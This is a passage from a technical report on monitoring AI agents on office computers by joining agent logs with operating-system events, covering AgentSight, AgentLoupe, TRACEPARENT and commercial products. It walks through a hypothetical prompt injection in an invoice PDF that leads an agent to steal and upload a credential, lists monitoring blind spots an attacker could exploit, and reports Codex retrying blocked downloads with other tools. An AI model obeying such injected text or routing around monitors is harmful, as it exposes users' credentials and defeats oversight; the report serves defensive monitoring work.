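| Write `combine.py` | The whole script | File path | One `Write` call with its size |
| Run the script | Command and printed output | Command | One `Bash` call, successful, with its duration |
| Open the credential file | No event | No event | No event |
| Send it to the outside address | No event | No event | No event |

All three sources record the command `python combine.py` as a single entry, with no separate entries for what the Python process did. The hook log would be the same for the clean and injected runs, apart from times and identifiers. In the default telemetry, the call that writes the script would be slightly larger in the injected run, because the script has a few more lines. But the model could easily write a longer script for an innocent reason, so an alarm based on this difference would be unreliable.

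Detailed tool logging would add the commands and file paths, but it could miss the script's extra lines if they fell beyond the 512-character limit on arguments. The company would need the transcript, the full requests or the traces with tool content to read the whole script and the white paragraph.

Even the transcript wouldn't show the upload if the code for it had come with the installed package. The harness records what it passes to the shell and what the shell returns, but not the files and connections that the shell's child processes open.

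### Recorded reasoning

Some transcripts also contain the model's reasoning. OpenClaw saves it in blocks labelled `thinking`, which may show how the model interpreted a request and why it chose a tool. Gruber and Hilgert regard these blocks as a new kind of evidence, since ordinary software leaves nothing like them. OpenClaw can save only the reasoning that the model's provider returns, which is the full text for some models and a summary for current Claude and Gemini models.

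Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and useful. They also cite tests, including some by the providers, in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. The actual cause of a choice may therefore be missing from the recorded reasoning.

In the injected run, the agent might write in a reasoning block that the supplier requires verification, which would lead an investigator straight to the right PDF. It might instead write only that it is creating a script to combine twelve invoices, which wouldn't rule out the white paragraph as the cause. Running the request again wouldn't establish the cause either, because the model may act differently the second time. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a text file of things to check.

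The tool calls are stronger evidence than the reasoning because `combine.py` contains the code that the harness sent to be run, regardless of what the model wrote about its plans.

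## What the operating system records

A security sensor can record the Python process opening the credential file even if the code that opened it came with a package and doesn't appear in the agent record. On a company laptop, the sensor is usually part of an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product.

### What an event contains

A process event records the start of a program. On a Mac, according to Apple's *es_event_exec_t*, the event includes the new process, its arguments, its environment variables (settings it receives from the program that started it) and the files it already has open. Sensors also record the parent process, the account and the time.

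A program's command-line arguments often show why it was run. Sophos's *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes Codex trying to download a Python installer on a Windows machine. Codex first ran `certutil.exe`, a certificate tool that attackers often misuse for downloads, and the recorded event included the installer's full address on python.org. Sophos's software blocked that command and several variations over about ten minutes. Codex then tried another Windows tool, `bitsadmin.exe`, and the software blocked that too. The events did not record what anyone had asked Codex to do.

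A file event records the process, the path, the time and the operation, such as opening, writing, renaming or deleting, but usually not the file's contents. A developer on Apple's *Endpoint Security* forum complained that the macOS event for a write gives the file's size before the write but no information about what changed. Sophos had the same problem when Cursor used a script to put a file in the Windows startup folder, from which Windows runs programs at login. The analysts had the command and both file paths, and the file name suggested an application called EZConvert, but they couldn't confirm the intent without the script's contents.

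A network event contains the process, the remote address, the port and the time. The address is a number, and it can be hard to find the name of the service behind it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a Windows program that looks for the name in the computer's DNS cache, a temporary list of recent name lookups. In the paper's tests, names stayed there for one to five minutes. After that, if many websites share the address, the program may not be able to tell which one the process contacted. Some sensors get the name from the connection itself. CrowdStrike's *Enhanced Network Visibility* describes a Mac sensor that records the server name from the message that opens an encrypted connection, though the data that follows is still encrypted.

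In the injected invoice run, the main events would look like this:

| Event | What it contains | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Python starts | `python combine.py`, the shell as parent, the clerk's account, the time | The clerk's request and the text of the script |
| Python opens the credential file | The path, the process, the time | The password and what the script did with it |
| Python connects to the outside address | The address, the port, the process, the time, perhaps a host name | The data sent and the reason for sending it |

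The events would therefore give an investigator strong grounds for suspicion, but they wouldn't prove that the password left the laptop.

### Collecting events on each system

On Linux, sensors increasingly use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and can't corrupt memory. Zheng and colleagues attach such programs to the start of processes and to system calls including `openat2`, `connect` and `execve`. Developers can monitor almost any system call this way, but the raw events need some processing. For example, when a process writes to a file, the system call identifies the file only by a number that the kernel assigned when the process opened it. AgentSight tracks these numbers and converts them to file paths. Linux also has an older audit system, which logs the system calls that match an administrator's rules.

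On Windows, the kernel and other software publish events through Event Tracing for Windows (ETW). Security products can also install drivers that the kernel notifies when a process starts, using a kernel callback. To monitor files, they can use a minifilter, a driver that handles file operations on their way to the disk. Elastic's *What kernels tell you about security events* notes that minifilters have many other uses. Companies without an EDR product often use Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool. Canale and Soulis list its event 1 for process starts, event 3 for connections and event 22 for DNS queries. Event 22 includes the process that made the query, so a company that turns it on doesn't have to search the DNS cache before the name expires.

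Apple introduced the Endpoint Security framework on macOS to replace several older facilities, including the OpenBSM audit trail, and to spare security companies from writing their own kernel extensions. A sensor subscribes to selected types of event. Authorisation events let the sensor allow or deny an action before it happens, while notification events only report it. Apple's *es_event_type_t* lists dozens of both kinds for processes and files, but its socket events cover only connections between programs on the same machine.

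For a long time, a Mac sensor needed a separate component, a Network Extension, to monitor internet traffic. In March 2026, macOS 26.4 added several events without names or documentation. Wardle (2026), in *Building a Firewall ...via Endpoint Security!?*, subscribed to them, printed the raw bytes and ran `curl google.com`. He found that two of them report outgoing connections, one before the connection and one after, and that both include the process, host name and address. Phorion's *Reverse Engineering macOS 26.4's Undocumented Socket Bind Events* identifies two more, which report when a program claims a network port. Wardle decided not to release a version of his firewall that used the connection events, partly because Apple could change them at any time.

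| | Linux | Windows | macOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main facilities | eBPF, the audit system | ETW, kernel callbacks, minifilters | Endpoint Security |
| Processes | System calls such as `execve` | Sysmon event 1, kernel callbacks | Start, fork and exit events |
| Files | System calls such as `openat2` | Minifilters | Open, create, write, rename and delete events |
| Internet connections | System calls such as `connect` | Sysmon events 3 and 22 | A Network Extension, or undocumented events since 26.4 |

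A developer on Apple's forum also reports receiving the event for closing a file before the event for opening it. Others there point out that macOS can drop notifications when a sensor's queue is full, so a missing event on a Mac is weak evidence that nothing happened.

### From Linux prototypes to office computers

Much of the research on monitoring agents at the operating-system level uses Linux. Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on an Ubuntu server. Sandler's *From Prompts to Processes* demonstrates a commercial tool, AgentSH, in a Linux container. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes a tool that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. CNCF acknowledges that if an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti detects the two commands but not what the program does. To monitor the program itself on Linux, CNCF recommends the kernel sensor of Falco, an open-source security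 tool.

An accounts clerk most likely uses Windows or a Mac. Both systems expose the basic events, so the bigger gap is in testing. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) sketches a Windows design that would match ETW events with identifiers for an agent's actions, but the sketch doesn't show how well the matching would work.

Canale and Soulis (2026) built Agent Detector, a Windows program that scans office computers every hour for AI agents the company hasn't approved. They tested it on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 ordinary workloads, running each five times. It found every agent in most of that agent's runs, and a scan took about 154 milliseconds. An agent that ran only intermittently showed up in about one scan in three, because the program checks only what is present during the scan. Continuous logging with Sysmon would catch more of these short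 runs, but Canale and Soulis didn't test it.

Their test also shows how much can depend on a network event's destination. They paired agents with programs that ran the same script and connected in the same pattern, but to a service unrelated to AI. Two simple rules based only on processes and the presence of connections flagged every one of these programs as an agent. Agent Detector, which also checks which service a program contacts, flagged none.

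Agent Detector finds agents but doesn't keep a full history of what they do. EDR data comes closer to one. Sophos examined a week of alerts from its Windows customers in June 2026 and traced them to processes that coding agents had started. Counted per machine, rules about stored credentials accounted for 56.2% of the alerts that blocked something. In one case, Claude Code used an add-on to control a browser, and the process tree ran from a shell through two more programs to PowerShell, which decrypted saved browser data. Sophos considered this almost certainly harmless but thought its rule was right to block it.

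Elastic found similar evidence on a developer's Mac, where a Claude Code session had made a local service reachable from the internet. The steps appeared as ordinary process, file and network events under the agent, so existing sensors can capture much of what agents do on office systems. macOS 27 should make it easier to monitor a single agent, because it lets a sensor subscribe only to the descendants of a particular process. A developer who tried this in a virtual machine reported on Apple's forum that it observed the processes under test.

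### Many events for each action

A complete system record can be very large. In one AgentSight test, an agent had to download and build a small C project, and a hidden prompt told it to send the system's list of user accounts to an outside server. The job produced 521 events, which AgentSight merged into 37. In another test, six Claude Code agents working together produced 3,153 events even after merging.

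AgentSight limits the volume of events by filtering inside the kernel, so only those from the agent and its descendant processes reach the rest of the program. With this filter, monitoring slowed three programming tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, or 2.9% on average. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times with monitoring and three times without, so small differences between the tasks may be noise.

Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports an "early insight" from Sysdig that about seven processes are visible to the kernel for every action an agent logs. The announcement gives no sample size, period or counting method, and Sysdig sells a product for monitoring agents, so it has an interest in showing that agents' own logs are inadequate.

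The number depends heavily on what counts as an action. A harness can usually read a file without starting a process. If an agent read four files for every shell command it ran, each command would have to start about 35 processes to bring the average to seven. An average of seven would be much easier to reach if Sysdig counted only commands. The figure supports the point that one log entry can hide many processes, but a company shouldn't use it to plan storage. It also leaves out file and network events, which can be much more numerous.

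Some sensors save space by not logging ordinary file reads. In the injected run, such a sensor would not record the opening of the credential file, only a connection to an unfamiliar address.

### Agents in virtual machines

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. When a program inside it starts a process or opens a file, the request goes to that kernel, so a sensor on the host laptop receives no event. The host sensor may record the whole VM as a single process.

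Cowork divides its work between the laptop and a Linux VM. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the agent loop runs directly on the laptop, along with file reads and writes in the folders the user has connected, web fetches and local MCP servers. Shell commands and any code that Claude writes run in the VM, where Anthropic says EDR tools can't inspect activity. Some companies that joined during the research preview still have an older design. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* describes a version in which the agent itself ran in the VM, which would leave even less for a host sensor to record.

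If the clerk used the current version of Cowork, the host sensor could record the agent reading the twelve PDFs with its file tool, but it would miss the package installation and the start of Python. The VM would probably prevent the script from opening a credential file in the clerk's home folder unless the clerk had connected that folder, and its network rules might block the upload. But if the password were in the invoice folder and the rules allowed the connection, the script could read and send the password without producing a file event on the host.

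The company would then depend mainly on Cowork's telemetry, because Anthropic doesn't include Cowork activity in its audit logs, Compliance API or data exports. The telemetry lists the connected folders and the name of each tool, and administrators can add the arguments. But neither record would list the files that `combine.py` opened or the connections it made.

Other VMs cause the same problem. For example, Agent Detector misses agents in WSL 2, the Windows feature that runs Linux in a VM. Containers package a program with the files it needs. On Linux, they share the host's kernel, so an eBPF sensor on the host can observe them, but on Windows and macOS, Linux containers normally run inside a VM. A company that controls the VM or container can put a sensor inside it, as Sandler does with AgentSH.

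### Work without a new process

Many tool calls run inside the harness process. When the agent reads an invoice with its built-in file tool, the kernel handles the request, and a sensor can log it as a file event. But no new process starts, so there is no command line to explain the event. The harness process also reads its settings, saves the transcript and contacts the model provider, and the process name alone doesn't distinguish these actions from tool calls.

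Agent Detector flags a process as an unknown agent if it contacts a language model and has a shell or similar program among its child or grandchild processes. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an agent can evade this rule by editing files, making web requests or controlling a browser from within its own process.

Sometimes a different process carries out a program's request. On a Mac, a system service called `mDNSResponder` looks up internet names for other programs, so some of Wardle's events listed it as the responsible process. The event that follows a connection can include the path of the program that made the original request. File synchronisation is harder to trace. A developer on Apple's forum who was trying to trace writes to iCloud Drive found log entries from a background service, but no way to follow a request from one process to the next. An agent's clicks in another program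 are similarly hard to trace, because that program then makes the system calls.

### Changes on remote services

Suppose the clerk also asks the agent to mark the twelve invoices as paid in an online accounting system, which the agent reaches through MCP. If the MCP server is remote, the host sensor may record a connection from the harness to the accounting company. Programs often reuse an open connection, so the same event could cover an update to one invoice or to all twelve, and it would look the same if the agent had deleted the invoices instead.

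A local MCP server leaves slightly more evidence. The harness starts it as a separate process, so the sensor can record its command line and attribute its connections to it. The harness and the server exchange messages through a direct channel that sensors usually don't log, so the sensor would have no separate event for each tool call.

The agent record can fill part of the gap. With tool details turned on, Cowork's telemetry includes the MCP server name, tool name and arguments, which might list the invoice numbers. A successful result shows only that the server reported success. To confirm the change, the company needs the accounting system's own log and a way to match its entries with the agent's tool calls.

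## Inferring the link from ancestry, timing and matching text

In the injected invoice run, the agent record contains the command `python combine.py`, and the system record contains a Python process opening a credential file. Connecting them requires a causal link, a justified statement that a particular system effect happened because of a particular instruction or model response. A company can infer such links by collecting the two records separately and joining them afterwards, using clues such as which process started which, how soon one event followed another, and whether the same file name appears in both. Every inferred link may be wrong because the records share no identifier.

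If a company used Prempti to check tool calls and, as CNCF recommends, Falco's kernel sensor to monitor system calls, it would still have to work out which system calls came from which tool call. AgentSight, the Linux tool by Zheng and colleagues, tries to do this automatically.

### Reading the model's traffic

AgentSight gets its agent record without help from the harness. The harness encrypts its traffic to the model with TLS, the usual encryption for web connections, and like most programs it does this through a library such as OpenSSL. It sends a request by passing readable text to the library's `SSL_write` function, which encrypts it, and receives a reply by calling `SSL_read`, which returns the decrypted text. Zheng and colleagues attach a uprobe to each function. A uprobe is a small eBPF program that runs whenever another program calls a chosen function. The uprobes copy the text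 before encryption or after decryption, so AgentSight doesn't have to break the encryption or send the traffic through a gateway.

The model's reply usually arrives in many small pieces, which AgentSight reassembles. A second set of probes records process starts and system calls in the kernel. Every probe runs in the context of the process that triggered it, so both streams include process IDs. AgentSight can therefore link a reply to the process that received it, say process 4120, and identify a shell, process 4188, as a child of that process.

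The probes only work if AgentSight can find the encryption functions. Claude Code and Node.js, which many agents run on, each contain their own copy of the encryption library instead of using the system's. In the current documentation, Zheng and colleagues explain that AgentSight finds this copy when it starts the agent itself, but a user who attaches it to a running Claude Code has to supply the program's location. Cursor is harder to monitor because its encryption code is in a file without the function names that AgentSight would look for. Its messages also use a binary format that AgentSight can't interpret, so even a successful capture would produce no model events.

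The probes also need administrator rights and Linux. On Windows and macOS, AgentSight instead reads the transcripts that agents save, so an accounts clerk's employer would probably get a convenient view of the agent's own record but no independent copy of the traffic. The probes collect prompts, responses and network headers, and the documentation advises users to treat the database as sensitive.

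### Joining the two streams

AgentSight uses three signals to join the streams:

- **Process lineage:** did the event come from the harness or one of its descendants?
- **Temporal proximity:** did the event happen shortly after a model response? AgentSight uses a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Argument matching:** does a file name, web address or command in a model response also appear in the arguments of a later system call?

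Suppose the clerk's laptop ran Linux and AgentSight recorded the end of the injected run. The times below are invented. Response A contains a request for the harness to write the script, and response B contains a request to run it.

| Time | Event | From the harness or a descendant? | Time since the last response | Matching text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:14.000 | Response A arrives | | | |
| 10:02:14.060 | Harness writes `combine.py` | Yes | 60 ms | File name, in A |
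| 10:02:17.200 | Response B arrives | | | |
| 10:02:17.280 | Python starts | Yes | 80 ms | Whole command, in B |
| 10:02:17.600 | Python opens the first PDF | Yes | 400 ms | File name, in an earlier response that asked to read it |
| 10:02:18.900 | Python opens the credential file | Yes | 1,700 ms | Path, in A |
| 10:02:19.100 | Python connects to the outside address | Yes | 1,900 ms | Host name, in A |
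| 10:02:19.500 | Python saves `invoices.xlsx` | Yes | 2,300 ms | File name, in A |

Lineage covers all six effects, but it shows only that they came from this agent. A harness process can run all day and handle dozens of requests, so the monitor also needs timing and matching text to link each effect to a particular response.

With a 500-millisecond window, timing links the first three effects but misses the last three, including both steps of the theft. Matching text connects the credential file to response A, which contained the script, but response B made the script run, so both responses are causes. Matching the host name is less certain because the `connect` system call contains a numeric address, and the monitor has to map that address to a name.

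The signals are most useful in combination. Timing and the matching command link the start of Python to response B. Lineage then extends that link to everything the Python process does, however long it takes, and the matching path shows that the code came from response A. Zheng and colleagues don't explain how their engine weighs the signals or what it does when they conflict. They write that the signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", but they also call this stage heuristic linking, which is more accurate.

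The matching that Zheng and colleagues describe links model responses to system calls, but doesn't extend back to the text that influenced a response, which here is the invoice. AgentSight would still have captured the white paragraph, because the harness sent it to the model with the rest of the invoice text before response A. The outside address appears in both the paragraph and the script, so a person could use it to trace the connection back to the PDF.

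AgentSight leaves that kind of reasoning to a second model. It formats the joined trace as a log and prompts the second model to analyse it as a security analyst would. The model returns a written explanation with a confidence score. This analysis runs in the background to avoid delaying the agent, so the clerk's password could be stolen before the explanation arrives. The analysis also depends on the join being correct. If AgentSight attached the credential read to the wrong response, even an excellent model would be assessing a sequence of events that never happened.

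### When process lineage is wrong

The fact that a process descends from the harness doesn't prove that anyone asked for what it did. In *Codex Asks What Linux It Is Running On 96 Times*, grith, a company that makes software for supervising agents, describes asking Codex and Claude Code five times each to reply with the single word "ok". Codex ran `lsb_release -a`, a command that reports which version of Linux is installed, about 96 times per session. Claude Code started four processes for the same task. A monitor that relied on lineage would correctly trace the `lsb_release` processes to Codex, but it would also link them to the request, which didn't call for them.

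Process numbers can also cause false links, because the kernel reuses a number after a process ends. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent-Warden* that a monitor which stores its information under process numbers must handle this reuse carefully. If it kept an old entry for one of the agent's processes, it could attribute the next program with that number to the agent.

Lineage misses work that the agent hands to a background service. Suppose the injected script gave the credential file to the laptop's mail service instead of connecting to the outside address itself. The mail service started when the laptop booted, so it isn't a descendant of the harness, and its connection would appear unrelated to the agent. AgentSight's kernel filter would also discard the connection event, so nobody could link it to the agent later.

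The same problem arises when the agent writes a file that an unrelated program reads later. Cui and colleagues, comparing AgentSight with their own tool, point out that the AgentSight paper doesn't specify how a link would pass from the file to the program that later reads it.

### When timing is wrong

A short window works best when one agent does one thing at a time. Suppose six subagents share a harness process and each receives a model response every five seconds, at unrelated moments. When one subagent causes an effect, each of the other five has a 10% chance of having received a response in the previous half second. The chance that at least one of them did is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. In that case, two or more responses could plausibly have caused the effect, and choosing the most recent could produce a false link. Lineage wouldn't help, because all six subagents use the same process.

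A false link can occur even with only one agent. The harness saves transcripts and contacts other servers on its own schedule, and some of this activity will by chance fall within half a second of a response.

The window also misses real links. If the clerk approves commands manually and takes eight seconds to click "allow", the command starts eight seconds after the response that requested it. A ten-second window would cover the delay, but in the six-subagent example every other subagent would also have received a response within that window. A scheduled job can run hours later, and Bao and colleagues use such a job to show why no practical window is long enough.

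### When matching text is wrong

A programmer's laptop may contain hundreds of files called `config.json` or `index.js`, and a model response often gives only the name or a relative path. If two subagents edit `config.json` in different projects, a monitor that compares only names could link either edit to either response. A full path is better evidence, but a response may mention one without asking the harness to do anything with it. For example, the model might write "I left `/home/clerk/payments.csv` unchanged" just before an unrelated script opens that file.

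Matching misses names that don't appear in the response. The command `npm test` can open thousands of files without naming any of them. A script can also build a path from pieces while it runs, for convenience or to avoid detection. If the upload code in the injected run had come with the installed package, neither the credential path nor the outside address would be in response A. Lineage would still show that the Python process started by response B opened the file, but nothing would show where the instruction to open it came from.

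### Errors that overlap

Using three signals is much better than using one if they fail for different reasons. When a user delays clicking to approve a command, timing can't reliably link the model's response to the command's execution. But the command in the response still exactly matches the command that runs, so the monitor can recover the link.

In some ordinary situations, several signals fail at once. If two subagents in the same harness process both run `npm test` within half a second, the commands have the same ancestor, similar timing and identical text. The monitor would need another signal, such as the folder each command ran in, to tell them apart. If the agent hands a job to a background service to run later, neither ancestry nor timing links the job to the agent, and an attacker can arrange this deliberately.

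If the model runs on the laptop, the harness may communicate with it through an unencrypted local connection or load it into its own process. In either case, the harness doesn't call `SSL_write` or `SSL_read` for the model, so probes on those functions capture no prompt or response. Lineage would still group the agent's effects together, but timing and text matching would have no response to compare them with. The monitor would have to read the local connection or fall back on the harness's transcript.

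### What the tests measured

The slowdown from running AgentSight is reasonably well established. Zheng and colleagues ran a three-run test, and Bao and colleagues later timed AgentSight on similar tasks, with five runs per task, as a comparison for their own tool. The two tests used different projects, computers and versions of Claude Code, so only the rough size of the slowdown is comparable.

| Task | Zheng and colleagues: without and with AgentSight | Slowdown | Bao and colleagues: without and with AgentSight | Slowdown |
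|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code project | 127.98 s, 132.33 s | 3.4% | 167.14 s, 174.70 s | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s, 23.64 s | 4.9% | 100.40 s, 102.90 s | 2.5% |
| Compiling | 92.40 s, 92.72 s | 0.4% | 23.00 s, 23.40 s | 1.7% |

The mean slowdown was 2.9% in both tests. This agreement is more convincing because Bao and colleagues were presenting a rival tool and had no reason to favor AgentSight.

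The evidence about the links is much weaker. In the main security test, the C project's README file sent the agent to a web page where hidden text disguised a command to upload the list of user accounts as a necessary build step. AgentSight recorded the sequence from the first web request to the upload. The second model gave the trace a high-confidence attack score, with the explanation that the actions didn't fit the agent's stated goal.

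This shows that the whole system can work on a real attack, but not how often the links are right. Merging the 521 events into 37 shortened the trace, but it doesn't establish that AgentSight attached each of the 37 to the correct response. Zheng and colleagues also don't report a comparable set of harmless runs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

The other two AgentSight case studies don't fill the gap. In one, an agent kept repeating a web search call with the wrong arguments, despite getting an error each time. AgentSight's second model identified the loop, but it could do so from the calls and error messages, with little need to link them to system effects. In the other, AgentSight showed that some of the six Claude Code agents working together were waiting for one another because of locked files. This finding about the group is useful, and it could still hold if many individual events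 were linked incorrectly. But the run had 3,153 events after merging, so if even 1% of them were attached to the wrong response, an investigator would face about 32 false links.

To measure link accuracy, researchers would need runs in which they already knew the cause of every effect. They could have several agents create files with unique names while ordinary programs did similar work in the background, then repeat the test with common names, delayed jobs and background services. They would need to measure both precision, the share of the monitor's links that are correct, and recall, the share of the real links that it finds. A monitor that linked every event on the laptop to the clerk's request would have perfect recall but low precision, because it would also report a huge number of false links. As of October 2026, Bao and colleagues still listed such measurements as future work for their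 tool.

### Commercial products

Between September and November 2026, three security companies announced products that join agent activity with endpoint data. CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian on 1 September, promising a "causal chain" from the user's prompt, identity, tool calls and skills to "every downstream system action". In a blog post from the same day, CrowdStrike (2026) limited the claim to supported agents.

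CrowdStrike's *Falcon Guardian* product page lists three sources of data: the company's existing sensor, which records processes and files; a network component that inspects AI traffic on the endpoint; and hooks that collect information inside agents such as Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenCode and Cursor. A database called Agent Graph connects them. The hooks could make this join more reliable than AgentSight's because a hook script runs as a child process of the harness. The sensor could therefore connect the hook's report of a tool call to the right process tree without relying on a time window. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether Agent Graph does this. The company's blog post includes Linux endpoints in its description of agent discovery, but the product page lists Linux as coming soon.

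SentinelOne's Singularity Agentic Detection and Response (ADR) entered early access on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *SentinelOne Opens AI Agent Detection Product to Early Access* (2026). Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents* describes its Unified Storyline, a graph that shows the user's request, the AI assistant, the MCP server that supplied a tool, and the file or process that followed. In an interview with Alspach (2026), *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*, the product chief explained that the company combines two endpoint programs, its EDR sensor and software from Prompt Security, which it acquired.

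Corde is right that network gateways miss most of what agents do, because a gateway can't record local file operations. His own explanation is partly that Claude arrives on the device as a virtual machine with the language model inside it, which is wrong because Claude's models run on remote servers. The virtual machine is a problem for his own product, because a sensor on the host can't normally inspect the commands that Cowork runs inside it. The announcement mentions Cowork but doesn't explain how Unified Storyline would include those commands.

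Sysdig released AI Defense for macOS and Windows on 4 November. It combines a kernel-level record with instrumentation inside the harness. The instrumentation captures the tools, MCP servers, skills and plugins that an agent calls, along with their arguments and targets. An action graph pairs what the agent said it was doing with what it did. Loris Degioanni, Sysdig's founder, says that a mismatch between the two counts as a detection.

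That idea is promising, because a successful tool call can conceal something like the credential read. But it makes accurate linking especially important. If the product linked one subagent's file deletion to another subagent's request to read a file, it would report a disagreement that didn't exist, and if it missed a link, it could overlook a real disagreement. By Sysdig's own early figure, the product has to connect each logged action with about seven processes, which gives it many chances to make either mistake.

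All three companies collect data from inside or close to the agent as well as from the operating system, which should give them more evidence for links than AgentSight's probes provide. None of their announcements explains the rule for joining the data, and no precision or recall figures for the links appear to be public as of early December 2026. A company considering one of these products could run the unique-file test itself, for example during Sysdig's 14-day trial.

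## Carrying the link with identifiers and labels

If work carries an identifier from the start, a monitor doesn't have to infer which request caused an effect. The harness or the monitor creates a number when the clerk's instruction arrives, and the processes and files involved in the work each carry a copy. An investigator who finds the number next to a network connection can then look up the request without using a time window or comparing file names. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) treats a shared identifier as stronger evidence than a link inferred from timing or text.

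Programs can pass the identifier along themselves, but this works only if every program supports it. Alternatively, a kernel monitor can label processes and files regardless of what the programs do.

### The TRACEPARENT variable

Claude Code uses the cooperative method. When tracing is on, it gives each shell command an environment variable called `TRACEPARENT`. The value follows W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard for tracking one request across many web services, which includes this example:

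```text
00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

| Part | Length | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `00` | 2 digits | Version of the format |
| `4bf92f...0e4736` | 32 digits | The trace, meaning the whole request |
| `00f067...a902b7` | 16 digits | The parent, meaning the step that made this call |
| `01` | 2 digits | Flags; here, the caller may have recorded the trace |

The digits are hexadecimal. In an ordinary Claude Code session, each prompt starts a new trace, so the 32-digit number would identify the clerk's request. The 16-digit number would identify the running tool call.

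If `combine.py` contained tracing code, it would start by reading the variable and creating a span with the same trace number, a new 16-digit span number, and the span number from the variable as its parent. It would then send the span to the company's log server. If the script started another program, it would copy its environment, replace the parent number in the copy with its own span number, and pass the copy to that program. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* describes this procedure and was a release candidate in November 2026.

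The script would also need the address of the log server. Anthropic says that Claude Code doesn't pass its telemetry settings to the programs it starts, so someone has to set them again in the command. Claude Code also leaves out `TRACEPARENT` by default if it reaches the model through a custom address, such as a company gateway, so a company with a gateway has to turn on the setting that includes it. The same setting controls the header that Claude Code adds to its web requests, and some gateways reject headers they don't recognise.

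Claude Code sends the identifier in the header when it makes requests to MCP servers over HTTP. If the accounting company saved the identifier with each change, it could use its log to find which tool call marked an invoice as paid, which a sensor on the laptop can't do.

Claude Code can also receive an identifier from outside. When a script starts a non-interactive session with the `-p` flag, Claude Code reads `TRACEPARENT` from its environment and adds its spans to the script's trace. This would connect a nightly summary to the script that requested it. Interactive sessions ignore an inherited `TRACEPARENT` because it might be left over from something unrelated.

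### Programs that ignore the variable

The operating system copies `TRACEPARENT` from parent to child as plain text, but only a program with tracing code uses it to create a span. An ordinary Python script has no such code, and an attacker has no reason to add it. In the injected invoice run, the Python process would start with the variable set, open the credential file, connect to the outside address and exit. The trace would contain the span for the tool call and nothing beneath it.

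The variable could still be useful to a security sensor. Apple's process-start event includes the environment, so a sensor could take the trace number from Python's event and match it with the clerk's prompt, even if Python ignored the variable. Claude Code sets the value for a particular tool call, so this method could also distinguish two subagents that run `npm test` at the same moment, which ancestry, timing and matching text can't do. The sensor should probably save only this variable, since programs often receive passwords through their environment.

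The match would be reliable only if nobody tampered with the value. A process can delete or replace the variable before it starts another program. OpenTelemetry warns that other processes with the right permissions may read it, and W3C warns that attackers can forge trace numbers. Malware running under the clerk's account could copy the number from the agent's current job, and its own connections would appear to belong to that job.

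The variable also passes only from a process to the processes it starts. A background service that started when the laptop booted never receives it. If the agent writes a script for that service to run later, the script does not contain the identifier.

### Provenance graphs

Security researchers were tracing attacks through files long before AI agents existed. They use a provenance graph, whose nodes are processes, files and network connections and whose edges show that one could have affected another. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2005) describes BackTracker, an early tool for Linux. BackTracker treats a process as dependent on any file it reads, a file as dependent on any process that writes to it, and a new process as dependent on its parent.

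An investigator gives BackTracker something suspicious, such as a modified program. The tool reads the log backwards and picks out everything that could have affected it, given the order of events. For example, a process that read a file at 10:00 can't depend on a change made to it at 10:05.

King and Chen tested BackTracker on a computer they had deliberately left open to attack. One day's log contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Starting from a modified login program, BackTracker reduced this to 5,281 objects, still too many to examine by hand. Filters cut the graph to 24 objects. Some filters ignore chosen files or types of event, and King and Chen acknowledge that these filters can remove a vital link.

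### Dependence explosion

Many of the excess objects came from dependencies that were real but irrelevant. The bash shell reads `.bash_history` when it starts and commonly writes to it when it exits. The graph therefore connected each shell session to all the earlier ones, including those in which one of the researchers had logged in to look for intruders.

Researchers call this dependence explosion. Suppose the clerk gives the agent ten jobs in a day, and for each one the harness reads 12 new invoices and writes a spreadsheet. The invoices and spreadsheets have 10 × 12 = 120 real links between them. But a graph with a single node for the harness process must link each spreadsheet to every invoice the harness has read so far, which is 12 links for the first spreadsheet, 24 for the second and 120 for the tenth. The total is 12 × (1 + 2 + ... + 10) = 660, so 540 of the links are false.

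Running each job in a separate process would remove the false links, unless the jobs shared a file. If each process read the same notes file at the start and updated it at the end, the tenth spreadsheet would again have a path from all 120 invoices.

In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013) simulated an attack in which a user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes. One email contained a link to a malicious program. The graph showed 225 connections for Firefox, only one of which had delivered the program. Timing didn't identify that connection, because the one closest in time to the file's creation was to Google.

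Lee and colleagues reduced the graph by dividing each process into units. A unit is one pass through a program's main loop, such as the handling of one email. They also recorded when one unit passed data to another. The full graph had 354 edges, while the version with units had 23 and still led back to the phishing email.

The survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) concludes that algorithms applied to a coarse graph can only mitigate dependence explosion, and that the fundamental solution is to collect finer-grained data.

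### AgentLoupe's labels

AgentLoupe, the Linux tool that Bao and colleagues presented in autumn 2026, collects finer-grained data about agents by separating one prompt from the next. Like AgentSight, it uses eBPF to copy the harness's messages to the model before encryption. But it then assigns a number, the `chain_id`, and attaches it to the work that follows:

| Event | What happens to the label |
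|---|---|
| The harness sends the model a new, independent prompt | The sending thread gets a new number |
| A labelled process starts another | The child inherits the label |
| A labelled process writes a file | The file gets the label |
| A process opens or executes a labelled file | The process gets the file's label |
| A labelled process connects or sends data | The socket, the kernel's object for the connection, gets the label |
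| A process receives data through a labelled socket | The process gets the label |

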